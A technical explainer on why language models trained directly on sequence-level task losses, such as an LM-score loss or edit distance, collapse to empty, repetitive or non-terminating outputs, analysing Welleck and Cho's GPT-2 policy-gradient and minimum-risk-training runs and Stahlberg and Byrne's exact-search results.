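# Degenerate solutions when language models are optimised directly on sequence-level task losses: empty outputs, repetition and non-termination

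## What does it mean to train a text generator on a sequence-level loss?

A language model computes the probability of each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Engineers usually train one by likelihood, which means adjusting it to give high probability to text that people wrote. They can also train it on a sequence-level task loss, a single number that scores a whole generated text. One such loss is edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the output into a reference text. A lower loss is better, and a reward is a loss with its sign reversed.

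Training on a task loss sometimes ends in a degenerate solution, meaning a model that scores well by producing useless text, such as an empty string, a repeated phrase or a text that never ends. The loss may be at fault because the output that scores best is degenerate. The training method may go wrong even when the loss is reasonable. Or the model may have learned its data imperfectly before training on the task loss began. These causes are easy to confuse, and telling them apart requires some technical concepts.

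### How a model writes

Most current language models are autoregressive. They build a text from left to right, one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. For a prompt $X$ and the tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary; a decoding algorithm picks one, appends it, and runs the network again. The probability of a complete output $Y$ is the product of the steps, with $\theta$ standing for the network's parameters:

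$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{|Y|} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

The vocabulary includes an end-of-sequence token, and generation stops when the algorithm picks it. The length of a text therefore depends on this token's probability, which the network recomputes at every step. The network's usual final layer gives every token a probability above zero (Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues, 2020, *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*). So every finite text also has a probability above zero, including the empty text, where the end-of-sequence token comes first.

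Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step. Ancestral sampling draws each token at random according to the full probability distribution. Greedy decoding can miss the mode, which is the single most probable complete output. Suppose the first token is "A" with probability 0.6 or "B" with probability 0.4, that "A" has two continuations with probability 0.5 each, and that "B" has one with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding picks "A" and produces a text with probability 0.30, but a text starting with "B" has probability 0.36. Beam search makes such misses less likely by keeping several partial texts at each step. Top-k sampling draws at random from a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability passes a threshold.

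The choice of decoding algorithm can greatly affect how often a model fails to end its output. In *MLE-Guided Parameter Search for Task Loss Minimization in Neural Sequence Modeling*, Welleck and Cho (2020) decoded GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, greedily and by sampling after likelihood training on Wikipedia. Of the greedy outputs, 34% reached the 500-token limit without ending, compared with 0.1% of the sampled ones.

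### Two training losses

Take a dataset $D$ of prompts $X$ with human-written texts $Y$, write $\hat Y$ for an output of the model, and let $c(\hat Y, Y)$ be the task loss. The likelihood loss and the expected task loss are then

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLE}}(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\Big[-\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)\Big] \\
C(\theta) &= \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid X)}\big[c(\hat Y, Y)\big]
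\end{aligned}$$

In maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), each term of the loss scores the model's prediction of a human-written token given a human-written prefix, so the model never has to continue from its own words. In the expected task loss, the model writes all the text that is scored. Human text enters only through $c$, as a reference, and some losses use no reference. For example, the LM loss of Welleck and Cho is the negative log-probability that a fixed language model gives to the output.

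The two losses are also minimised by different distributions. The likelihood loss grows without limit as the probability of any human token in the data approaches zero, so a model must give reasonable probability to all of the data to do well. Its ideal solution reproduces the full distribution of human text. The expected task loss is an average over the model's outputs, weighted by their probability, so it is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the output with the lowest loss.

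Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, illustrate this with three candidate translations whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has an expected loss of −0.50. Changing the probabilities to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 ranks the candidates correctly and lowers the expected loss to −0.71. The loss still falls as the best candidate gains more probability, reaching −0.83 at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, and −1.0 when that candidate has all the probability. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the same objective can leave a present-day model with much of its probability on single outputs. This is harmless if the best-scoring output is a good translation, but the objective favours an empty string just as strongly if that is what scores best.

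### Why researchers wanted the task loss

The idea is older than neural text generation. Early statistical translation systems learned their parameters by likelihood. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, instead tuned a system for the accuracy of its translations. Neubig and Watanabe (2016), in *Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, call this line of work the second of two revolutions in the field's mathematics. Such a system scored each candidate translation as a weighted sum of features, and tuning set the weights, traditionally on about a thousand sentences. Tuning did not change the phrase tables, which had already been built from counts over a large body of human translations. One common feature was a word penalty, which builders added to compensate for the lower scores that language models give longer translations.

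Researchers returned to likelihood training when they adopted neural networks, which reopened the question. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, criticised this training on two grounds. First, researchers judged translations by BLEU, which measures how many short word strings an output shares with a reference, but trained the models on next-word prediction. Second, the model continues only human-written prefixes during training but continues its own in use, a problem they named exposure bias. After one wrong word, the prefix is unlike those the model trained on, so the next word is more likely to be wrong too, and errors accumulate. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added that greedy decoding uses only the top-ranked word at each step, whereas the likelihood loss optimises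 the entire distribution.

Ranzato and colleagues trained directly on the evaluation metric and got better scores than likelihood training on all three of their tasks. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 in German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 in image captioning. In summarisation, ROUGE-2, which counts how many of the reference's word pairs appear in the output, rose from 13.01 to 16.22. The gain was specific to the metric: their summariser trained on ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the likelihood-trained one. They also could not get the method to work from a random start, because with around 10,000 words to choose from at each step, random text almost never gets a useful score. They began from a likelihood-trained model instead. Shen and colleagues also reported significant gains over likelihood training, for three language pairs.

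Reinforcement learning for language models today has the same kind of objective. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, which maximises the log-likelihood of human demonstrations, with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which maximises the expected correctness of the model's own answers. If $c$ is 0 for a correct answer and 1 for a wrong one, maximising expected correctness is the same as minimising the expected task loss $C(\theta)$ above. The main difference is the scorer, which is now a program that runs unit tests or checks a final answer instead of BLEU. Damani and colleagues observe that such a reward specifies what counts as success but not how the model gets there.

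### Policy gradient

Training needs the gradient of the loss, the direction in which to nudge the parameters. The likelihood loss has an ordinary derivative. A task loss does not, since it scores discrete words, and a tiny change in $\theta$ either leaves the words alone or swaps one for another. Policy gradient methods avoid the problem by differentiating the probabilities of the outputs. For a fixed prompt, writing $c(\hat Y)$ for short:

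$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{\hat Y} p_\theta(\hat Y)\,c(\hat Y) = \sum_{\hat Y} c(\hat Y)\,\nabla_\theta p_\theta(\hat Y) = \sum_{\hat Y} p_\theta(\hat Y)\,c(\hat Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat Y) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat Y \sim p_\theta}\big[c(\hat Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\hat Y)\big]$$

The middle step uses the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$. The result doesn't require a derivative of $c$, and it is an average over the model's own outputs, so a few samples give an estimate. Subtracting a constant $b$, called a baseline, from $c$ makes the estimate less noisy. It leaves the average unchanged because $\mathbb{E}[\nabla \log p_\theta] = \nabla \sum p_\theta = \nabla 1 = 0$.

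To illustrate one update, suppose a toy model can produce only three texts, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. It has one adjustable score per text, and a softmax turns the scores into these probabilities. Sampling yields A, with a loss of 0.8, and B, with a loss of 0.4. The baseline is their mean, 0.6, so A is 0.2 worse than average and B is 0.2 better. The derivative of a text's log-probability with respect to its own score is one minus its probability, and with respect to another text's score it is minus that other text's probability. Averaged over the two samples, the gradient is +0.1 for A's score, −0.1 for B's and zero for C's. Training moves the scores against the gradient, so with a deliberately large step size of 5, A's score falls by 0.5 and B's rises by 0.5.

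| Text | Loss | Probability before | After, with baseline | After, without baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| C | not sampled | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The last column shows the update without a baseline. Both samples have a positive loss, so the update lowers the probability of both and raises that of C, a text that nobody scored. Such errors cancel over many draws, but each training step uses only a few, and Welleck and Cho note that the variance of the estimate grows with the length of the text. A method can go wrong in this way even when the loss is reasonable.

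In a real model $\log p_\theta(\hat Y)$ is a sum over tokens, so the single score weights the gradient of every token in a sampled output equally, whether or not that token did any harm. (Some versions let the baseline vary by position.) Ranzato and colleagues show that the gradient at each position takes almost exactly the same form as in likelihood training, with the sampled word in place of the human one and the score minus the baseline as a multiplier. A policy gradient step is therefore a likelihood step on the model's own text, reversed wherever the text scored worse than the baseline. PPO and GRPO, which *Reward-Aligned Distillation* (2026) lists among the current ways to optimise expected reward, refine this method. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation.

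### Minimum risk training

Shen and colleagues took another route to the same expected loss. Summing over all possible translations is out of the question, so minimum risk training (MRT) draws a small set $S$ of candidates and behaves as if no other outputs existed. It rescales the model's probabilities to add up to one within the set:

$$q_\theta(\hat Y \mid X, S) = \frac{p_\theta(\hat Y \mid X)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{Y' \in S} p_\theta(Y' \mid X)^{\alpha}}, \qquad C_{\text{MRT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D}\sum_{\hat Y \in S} q_\theta(\hat Y \mid X, S)\, c(\hat Y, Y)$$

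The exponent $\alpha$ controls how sharply $q_\theta$ favours the more probable candidates. Shen and colleagues sampled 100 candidates per sentence, dropped duplicates and added the human translation. Translation researchers have continued to use the method. *BLEURT Has Universal Translations* (2023) used it to examine automatic metrics, again replacing the intractable full space with a subset of candidates.

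With A and B from the toy model as candidates and $\alpha = 1$, the rescaled probabilities are 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and the risk is 0.625 × 0.8 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.65. The gradient, which Welleck and Cho derive, is

$$\nabla_\theta C_{\text{MRT}} = \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[c\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big] - \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}[c]\;\mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta\big]\Big)$$

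for a single prompt. The subtracted term works as a built-in baseline, equal to the average loss of the candidates. In the toy model it again lowers A's score and raises B's by the same amount.

Because of the rescaling, only the ratios between the candidates' probabilities affect the risk. If the model gave A and B probabilities of 0.0005 and 0.0003, and nearly all the rest to C, the risk would still be 0.65. For a given candidate set, then, the MRT objective does not depend on how much probability the model has moved outside the set. Adding the human translation to the set does not change this, because its probability also matters only relative to those of the other candidates.

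### Perplexity, repetition and non-termination

A falling task loss cannot reveal a degenerate solution, since a degenerate solution is one that scores well. Researchers therefore track other numbers alongside it. Perplexity measures how well the model still predicts human text $Y$ of $T$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)\Big)$$

The sentence "the band played in the hall and then left" has ten tokens, counting the end-of-sequence token. If the model gives each of them probability 0.5, the perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens every time. If it gives nine of them 0.5 and the tenth 0.001, the perplexity nearly doubles to (2⁹ × 1000)^(1/10), or about 3.7. Ranzato and colleagues give a perplexity of 50 for a good model on one of their datasets and near 10,000 for an untrained one, which is roughly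 the size of the vocabulary. Perplexity does not depend on the decoding algorithm, because computing it does not require the model to generate text.

The repetition rate belongs to an output. It is the share of four-token strings that duplicate an earlier one:

$$\text{repetition}(\hat Y) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of distinct four-token strings in } \hat Y}{\text{number of four-token strings in } \hat Y}$$

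The ten-token output "the tour was the tour was the tour was the" contains seven four-token strings, of which three are distinct, so its repetition rate is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. Human continuations of Wikipedia passages in Welleck and Cho's test set have an average rate of 0.011.

The non-termination rate is the share of $N$ outputs that reach a length limit $L$ with no end-of-sequence token:

$$\text{nonterm} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat Y^{(n)} \text{ has no end-of-sequence token within } L \text{ tokens}\big]$$

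With a limit of ten tokens, the looping output about the tour counts as 1 and the sentence about the band, which ends on its tenth token, counts as 0, so the rate over the pair is 0.5. Real limits are far higher. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues used 1,500 tokens for their small networks and 500 for GPT-2. A finite limit can't be used to distinguish an endless text from a very long one, so they set it well above the lengths in the training data where they could.

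An empty output scores perfectly on both of these rates because it has no four-token strings to repeat and it ends immediately. Average length therefore has to be reported with them. For the human continuations, it is about 108 tokens.

### Likelihood anchors

A likelihood anchor is any part of training that keeps the model close to the probabilities it learned from human text. It can be a likelihood loss mixed with the task loss, or a KL penalty, which grows as the model's output distribution moves away from the starting model's. *When Does Momentum Help in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) analyses an objective with a KL penalty, "expected reward minus $\gamma$ times the KL divergence from a fixed reference model".

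## What happened when GPT-2 was trained on such losses without a likelihood term?

Welleck and Cho (2020) ran the clearest controlled experiment on training with a task loss but no likelihood term. They started from a likelihood-trained GPT-2, trained it further on two task losses with both policy gradient and MRT, and ran each combination with and without likelihood training mixed in. The two methods were baselines for a new method they proposed, and the runs without likelihood appear only in an appendix. In their conclusion, they write that policy gradient and MRT both needed likelihood as an auxiliary loss in practice.

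### The experiment

The model was a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages to maximise likelihood. Welleck and Cho continued likelihood training for 400,000 steps on Wikitext-103, over 100 million words of Wikipedia articles, and kept the version with the lowest perplexity on held-out text. They split the articles at line breaks and used the first ten tokens of each piece as the prefix. The rest, followed by an end-of-sequence token, was the human continuation. This gave 874,556 pairs for training, 1,896 for validation and 2,162 for testing.

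The resulting model is the baseline, and all the task-loss runs began from it. The runs without a likelihood term had no penalty for distance from the baseline.

One of the two task losses was the LM loss, which used a fixed copy of the baseline as the scoring model and so trained the model to write text to which the baseline already assigned high probability. Welleck and Cho intended this loss to adjust the model so that it would work well with greedy decoding. The baseline's sampled outputs look normal, with an average of 110.5 tokens and a repetition rate of 0.018, but its greedy outputs loop and often never end. The LM loss is a sum over tokens, with no division by length. The other task loss was the edit distance between the output and the human continuation, divided by the length of the human continuation.

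Policy gradient and MRT both used four sampled outputs, compared with 100 candidates per sentence in Shen and colleagues' translation work. For policy gradient, Welleck and Cho subtracted a moving average from the loss. For MRT, they also tried adding the model's greedy output, the human continuation, or both to the candidate set.

They evaluated every model using greedy decoding with a 500-token limit. They stopped training with their own method once the task loss on validation data had not improved in ten consecutive checks, 100 batches apart. If they used the same rule for the policy gradient and MRT runs, a run could continue as long as the task loss kept improving, no matter how short its outputs became or how high its perplexity rose.

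### The runs without likelihood

The table gives Welleck and Cho's validation results for the baseline and for every policy gradient and MRT run without a likelihood term. The last column is the average negative log-probability per token of human text, in nats, which equals the natural logarithm of the perplexity.

| Training | LM loss | Edit distance | Non-termination | Repetition | Average length | Perplexity | Nats per token |
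|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (likelihood only) | 146.4 | 0.938 | 0.379 | 0.545 | 239.7 | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| **Trained on the LM loss** | | | | | | | |
| Policy gradient | 47.1 | 0.965 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.8 | 45.5 | 3.8 |
| MRT, samples only | 46.8 | 0.968 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 3.1 | 61.9 | 4.1 |
| MRT, with greedy output | 47.1 | 0.968 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 403.4 | 6.0 |
| MRT, with human text | 46.7 | 0.978 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.5 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 25.4 |
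| MRT, with both | 47.3 | 0.980 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.1 | 1.2 × 10¹² | 27.8 |
| **Trained on edit distance** | | | | | | | |
| Policy gradient | 106.5 | 0.895 | 0.016 | 0.196 | 57.8 | 25.6 | 3.2 |
| MRT, samples only | 159.5 | 0.890 | 0.000 | 0.553 | 43.6 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 24.3 |
| MRT, with greedy output | 116.5 | 0.877 | 0.000 | 0.678 | 47.3 | 208.5 | 5.3 |
| MRT, with human text | 151.1 | 0.925 | 0.138 | 0.367 | 126.9 | 52.4 | 4.0 |
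| MRT, with both | 694.7 | 0.959 | 0.419 | 0.443 | 270.7 | 60.9 | 4.1 |
| **Human continuations** | – | – | 0.000 | 0.009 | 107.7 | – | – |

Each row comes from a single random seed, so small differences between rows mean little. Welleck and Cho ran five seeds only for selected settings, which give some idea of the noise. With a little likelihood mixed in, policy gradient on the LM loss had a mean perplexity of 30.7 and a standard deviation of 7.3, compared with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the baseline. A gap such as the one between 45.5 and 61.9 could therefore easily be chance. Chance is less likely to explain a gap of ten orders of magnitude, although another seed might not reproduce its size. The example commands for policy gradient and MRT in the experiment's code release, *MLE-Guided Parameter Search (MGS)*, mix in likelihood, so anyone repeating the runs in the table would have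 to change that setting.

### Collapse under the LM loss

All five runs trained on the LM loss reduced it from 146.4 to about 47, and their average output shrank from 239.7 tokens to between 1.1 and 3.8. Welleck and Cho describe the results as empty or short sequences. If their lengths include the end-of-sequence token, at least nine in ten outputs were empty in the run that averaged 1.1 tokens.

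The runs used two training methods and four kinds of candidate set, yet their final losses were within 0.6 nats of one another. A fault in one method would be unlikely to produce such agreement. The agreement suggests that the loss itself favours very short text, and that any effective optimiser would train the model to produce it.

The collapse improved two of the measures because the model produced almost no text. The baseline failed to end 37.9% of its greedy outputs, and more than half of its four-token strings were repeats. After training on the LM loss, non-termination and repetition were at or very near zero, and repetition was slightly lower than in human text.

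The collapsed models lose nearly all of their text, which is obvious from average length but raises edit distance only slightly, from 0.938 for the baseline to between 0.965 and 0.980. An empty output has an edit distance of exactly 1, because every token of the human continuation has to be inserted. The baseline is already close to 1 because an open-ended prefix has many reasonable continuations, and a model rarely writes the one in the article.

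Welleck and Cho's sample outputs include examples of such short continuations. The table below describes greedy continuations of two prefixes from the validation set.

| Prefix | Baseline | Policy gradient, LM loss | Policy gradient, edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The British organized an expedition in early 1776 for" | Names a commander, then repeats the sentence about him without ending | "the Continental Army." | Names a destination and a commander, then ends |
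| "On The Joshua Tree Tour, 'Where the Streets" | Completes the song title, then lists "The Way You Make Me Feel" four times | "Have No Name'" | Completes the title, then adds a sentence listing two singles, both called "The Way" |

Welleck and Cho print these samples alongside results for policy gradient with some likelihood mixed in, so the samples probably come from those models. With the LM loss, those models' greedy outputs averaged 3.8 tokens on the test set, about the same as without likelihood. The first continuation completes its sentence well. The second finishes the song title but stops before the verb. So a model can write grammatical text and end it properly but still be useless for continuing an article.

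### What the LM loss of 47 consists of

A loss of 47 seems high for a one-token output. The explanation depends on whether the scoring model also scores the ten-token prefix. Welleck and Cho do not specify this, though their formula includes only the output.

The score appears to include it. In the run with an average length of 1.1 tokens, the loss was 47.3. If the output alone produced that score, the loss would be about 43 nats per token. A model that guessed uniformly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens would incur only 10.8 nats per token, and training to minimise the loss should have found outputs with a lower score. The loss is also almost the same for outputs averaging 1.1 and 3.8 tokens, which would be expected if most of it were fixed.

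Results for sampled outputs suggest a similar fixed amount. The baseline's samples averaged 110.5 tokens and a loss of 336.0. Samples from policy gradient with a little likelihood mixed in averaged 4.4 tokens and a loss of 53.2. A straight line through these two points gives a loss of about 41 nats at a length of zero. That is roughly four nats for each of the ten prefix tokens, which is plausible for the opening words of a paragraph. Part of the fixed amount could instead come from the end-of-sequence token, to which the scoring model assigns low probability in the middle of a sentence.

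If this inference is right, the collapsed outputs contribute only around six nats, and the runs were close to the lowest loss they could reach. The prefix can't have caused the collapse, because for a given prompt it adds the same amount to every output's score and so doesn't affect which output scores best.

### What perplexity adds

The LM loss is nearly the same in all five runs, but perplexity ranges from 45.5 to 1.2 × 10¹². Choosing the model with the lowest training loss, 46.7, would mean picking one with a perplexity of about 10¹¹, which had almost entirely lost the ability to predict human text.

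This is possible because the LM loss depends only on what the model writes. Two models that produce the same short outputs have the same loss, even if they assign different probabilities to texts they almost never produce. Perplexity does depend on those probabilities, because it is computed on human continuations.

Measured in nats, the baseline's loss is about 3.0 per human-written token. A perplexity of 1.2 × 10¹² is a loss of 27.8 nats per token, which means that the model gave human-written tokens a geometric mean probability of about 8 × 10⁻¹³. A model that spread its probability evenly over the vocabulary would do far better, with a perplexity of about 50,000, or 10.8 nats. The collapsed model must therefore put nearly all of its probability on tokens other than the human one, at least in some places. The average isn't enough to determine how many places. The loss could be about 28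 nats on every token, or the usual 3 on nine tokens in ten and about 250 on the rest.

A moderate perplexity is weak evidence that the outputs are not degenerate. Policy gradient training on the LM loss reduced the average output length to 3.8 tokens, but the perplexity was 45.5, only a little over twice the baseline's.

A simple calculation shows how a model can stop writing while still predicting human text fairly well. Suppose a model keeps the baseline's predictions but, at every position, moves a share $s$ of its probability from the other tokens to the end-of-sequence token. Each human token then keeps a fraction $1-s$ of its old probability, so

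$$\text{PPL}_{\text{new}} \approx \frac{\text{PPL}_{\text{old}}}{1-s}$$

ignoring the one position in each text where ending is correct. With $s = 0.54$, perplexity rises from 20.9 to about 45, an increase of less than 0.8 nats per token. But the end-of-sequence token now has more than half of the probability at every position, so greedy decoding ends every output immediately. Sampling would not help much, because each further token would have less than an even chance of appearing.

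The trained model did not change in exactly this way, since its greedy outputs contained a few tokens and, judging by the samples, tended to stop at natural points. But the calculation shows that changing the probability of ending can ruin a model's outputs while raising perplexity only slightly. The worst run was much more extreme. To reach its perplexity of 1.2 × 10¹² in the same way, the model would have to reduce the probability of each human-written token to less than 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of its original value.

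### Mixed results under edit distance

The runs trained on edit distance produced different kinds of output. Policy gradient reduced edit distance from 0.938 to 0.895, non-termination from 37.9% to 1.6% and repetition from 0.545 to 0.196, while perplexity rose by less than five points. Its outputs were about half as long as human ones, and their repetition rate was still about twenty times the human rate. By the measures in the table, they improved on the baseline's greedy outputs, so training without a likelihood term does not always lead to collapse.

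MRT was much less reliable. Welleck and Cho conclude that it found degenerate solutions, as measured by repetition, non-termination or perplexity. The problem appears in different measures from run to run.

When samples were the only candidates, perplexity was 3.4 × 10¹⁰, although most other measures looked good. Edit distance fell to 0.890, every output ended, and repetition was almost the same as in the baseline. Outputs averaged 43.6 tokens, which is short but not alarming. A researcher who looked only at the generated text would see repetition, which had been there from the start, but no sign that the model had become far worse at predicting human text.

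Adding the greedy output to the candidates gave the best edit distance in the table, 0.877, but also the highest repetition rate, 0.678. At that rate, about 30 of the 44 four-token strings in a 47-token output duplicate earlier ones. Perplexity rose tenfold to 208.5, but the repetition rate is the clearer warning, since the run with the lowest loss produced the most repetitive text.

The model degenerated less when the candidates included the human continuation. Non-termination fell to 13.8% and repetition to 0.367, both better than the baseline, but edit distance barely improved and perplexity was 52.4.

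The run with both extra candidates failed in a different way. Its edit distance worsened from 0.938 to 0.959, and 41.9% of its outputs never ended. This looks like a failure of the training method, since a degenerate text that the loss favours would have improved the score. The decoding algorithm may also have contributed. MRT trains on sampled outputs but the table reports greedy ones, so the loss on sampled outputs could have fallen while the greedy outputs got worse.

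### Two columns that need care

When some outputs never end, average length can wrongly suggest that a model usually writes too much. The baseline averaged 239.7 tokens, more than twice the human average, but 37.9% of its outputs ran to the 500-token limit. Those outputs contribute about 190 tokens to the average, so the ones that ended must have averaged about 81 tokens, somewhat shorter than human text. The same calculation for the MRT run with both extra candidates, which averaged 270.7 tokens overall, gives about 105 tokens for the outputs that ended, almost exactly the human length. In both cases, hardly any outputs are close to the average length. Reporting the length of finished outputs separately would avoid this problem.

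The edit-distance column is also hard to reconcile with the definition Welleck and Cho give. Turning a 500-token output into a 108-token reference takes at least 392 deletions, which would give a score of at least 3.6. More than a third of the baseline's outputs were 500 tokens long, yet its average score is only 0.938. The evaluation probably truncated long outputs before comparing them, or divided by a number larger than the reference length. Either would make the reported edit distance greatly understate the error caused by failing to stop, and would explain how a run with 41.9% non-termination could score within about 0.02 of the baseline.

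### How minimum risk training can lose human text

Every perplexity above 100 in the table comes from an MRT run. Perplexity under policy gradient reached 45.5 with the LM loss and 25.6 with edit distance. The difference may be partly due to how MRT rescales probabilities within its candidate set. This explanation is inferred from the MRT formula, and Welleck and Cho did not test it.

Because only the ratios between the candidates' probabilities matter, the MRT risk stays the same when the whole candidate set loses probability to other texts. It can even fall when this makes the model worse. Suppose the set contains a short output with a loss of 50 and a long one with a loss of 300. The model gives them probabilities of 0.02 and 0.01, and $\alpha = 1$. The rescaled probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, so the risk is about 133. Each of the following changes gives rescaled probabilities of 0.8 and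 0.2 and a risk of 100:

| Change | Short output | Long output | Combined probability | MRT risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 133 |
| Double the short output's probability | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Halve the long output's probability | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 100 |
| Cut both, the long one more | 0.0002 | 0.00005 | 0.00025 | 100 |

In the last row, almost 0.03 of the probability has moved to texts outside the set. If those texts have a loss of 400, the expected loss over all outputs rises by about 8, even though the MRT risk has fallen by 33. Policy gradient updates are noisy, but on average they account for this shift.

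A neural network uses the same parameters for every text, so an MRT update that makes one long candidate less probable can also affect human continuations outside the candidate set, and no part of the risk counteracts this. If each text had its own adjustable score, the update would leave the scores of texts outside the set unchanged.

Later updates only partly correct the problem. MRT draws new candidates from the model each time, so a bad text that has gained a lot of probability will soon appear among them and receive a score. But a human continuation that has lost probability will not appear, because the model no longer generates it. Once all four samples for a prompt are identical, that text's rescaled probability is 1 and the gradient for the prompt is zero. Training can therefore settle on an output without repairing damage to the rest of the distribution.

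Policy gradient also has no term that keeps the probability of human text high, and the policy gradient run on the LM loss collapsed to a few tokens. The argument explains why MRT might drift further, but it doesn't imply that policy gradient is safe.

### When the human text is a candidate

Adding the human continuation to the candidate set looks like an obvious remedy. Welleck and Cho point out that it brings the likelihood gradient of the human text, $Y^*$, into the MRT update. Writing $\bar c$ for the average loss of the candidates under the rescaled probabilities $q_\theta$, the relevant part of the gradient simplifies to

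$$\alpha\, q_\theta(Y^*)\,\big(c(Y^*) - \bar c\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y^*)$$

Gradient descent raises the probability of the human text when its task loss is below the average of the set, and lowers it when its loss is above that average. Likelihood training, by contrast, always pushes the probability up.

The human continuation is the reference, so its edit-distance loss is zero, the lowest possible. If the only other candidate has a loss of 0.94 and the two have equal weight, the average loss is 0.47, and the update makes the human text more probable because its loss is below average.

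Once the model has begun to write short texts, the human continuation usually has a much higher LM loss than the other candidates. An average human continuation has about 108 tokens at 3.0 nats each, for a total of roughly 330 nats, while the short outputs total only a few nats, excluding the prefix. A researcher might add the human continuation to the candidate set to keep the model close to human writing, but each update on a set that also contains short outputs makes the human text less probable.

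The perplexities fit this account:

| Task loss | Other candidates | Perplexity without human text | Perplexity with human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM loss | Samples | 61.9 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |
| LM loss | Samples and greedy output | 403.4 | 1.2 × 10¹² |
| Edit distance | Samples | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | 52.4 |
| Edit distance | Samples and greedy output | 208.5 | 60.9 |

Adding the human text raised perplexity by more than nine orders of magnitude in both comparisons under the LM loss and lowered it in both comparisons under edit distance. All four results are in the expected direction, but with one seed per run they are suggestive rather than conclusive. The size of the effect also depends on $q_\theta(Y^*)$. With $\alpha = 1$, a long human text has almost no weight compared with a short output to which the model gives high probability, so the downward push nearly disappears. A smaller $\alpha$ makes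 the weights more equal and preserves the push.

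## Why can an empty output score best?

The LM loss, which cut GPT-2's outputs to between one and four tokens, adds up a cost for every token in the output. Taking the logarithm of the product of token probabilities gives

$$-\log p(Y \mid X) = \sum_{t=1}^{|Y|} -\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, X)$$

No probability exceeds one, so no term in the sum of negative log-probabilities is below zero. Even a near-certain token adds a little to the sum, so later tokens can't offset what the early ones added, however well the text continues.

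The end-of-sequence token has a cost too, and a high one at positions where human text rarely ends. An empty output consists of this token alone. Suppose a model gives probability 10⁻¹⁰ to ending at once, which costs 23 nats. A twenty-token sentence at 3 nats per token costs 60 nats, so the empty output scores far better. If the tokens cost only 1 nat each, the sentence costs 20 nats and wins, but it would lose once it passed 23 tokens. In general, with an average cost of $h$ nats per token, the empty output scores better than a text of $n$ tokens when

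$$n\,h > -\log p(\text{end at once} \mid X)$$

The left side grows in proportion to length, so the right side can stay larger only if the probability of ending immediately shrinks exponentially with length. The average human continuation in Welleck and Cho's data has a negative log-probability of roughly 330 nats under the baseline. The empty output would score worse than that only if the baseline gave it a probability below about 10⁻¹⁴³.

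### Exact search for the mode

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, measured how often the empty output was the mode when a neural network translated 2,169 English sentences into German. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible twenty-token translations than atoms in the observable universe, so a program can't check them all. But because each added token lowers the probability, a search can drop a partial translation and all its continuations as soon as its probability falls below that of the best complete translation found so far. Stahlberg and Byrne started with the beam search result as the best translation and applied this rule until only the mode was left.

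| Search | Empty translations | Sentences where the search missed the mode | Output length divided by reference length | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 51.8% | None | 0.06 | 2.1 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | None | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Greedy | None | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |

The exact search made no search errors but produced by far the worst translations. Longer sentences fared worse, as the inequality predicts, and the mode was empty for almost all source sentences above 40 tokens. Two other architectures also had empty modes for 47.7% and 41.2% of sentences, and a larger, highly optimised model had them for 25.8%.

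Ruling out the empty translation did not help much. When Stahlberg and Byrne required outputs longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the best-scoring translations were only slightly longer than that minimum. Fixing the length worked better. Exact search matched beam search at 37.0 BLEU when its output had to be as long as beam search's, and reached 37.9 when it had to be as long as the human reference. Length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, raised exact search from 27.2 to 36.4 BLEU and brought the lengths back to normal.

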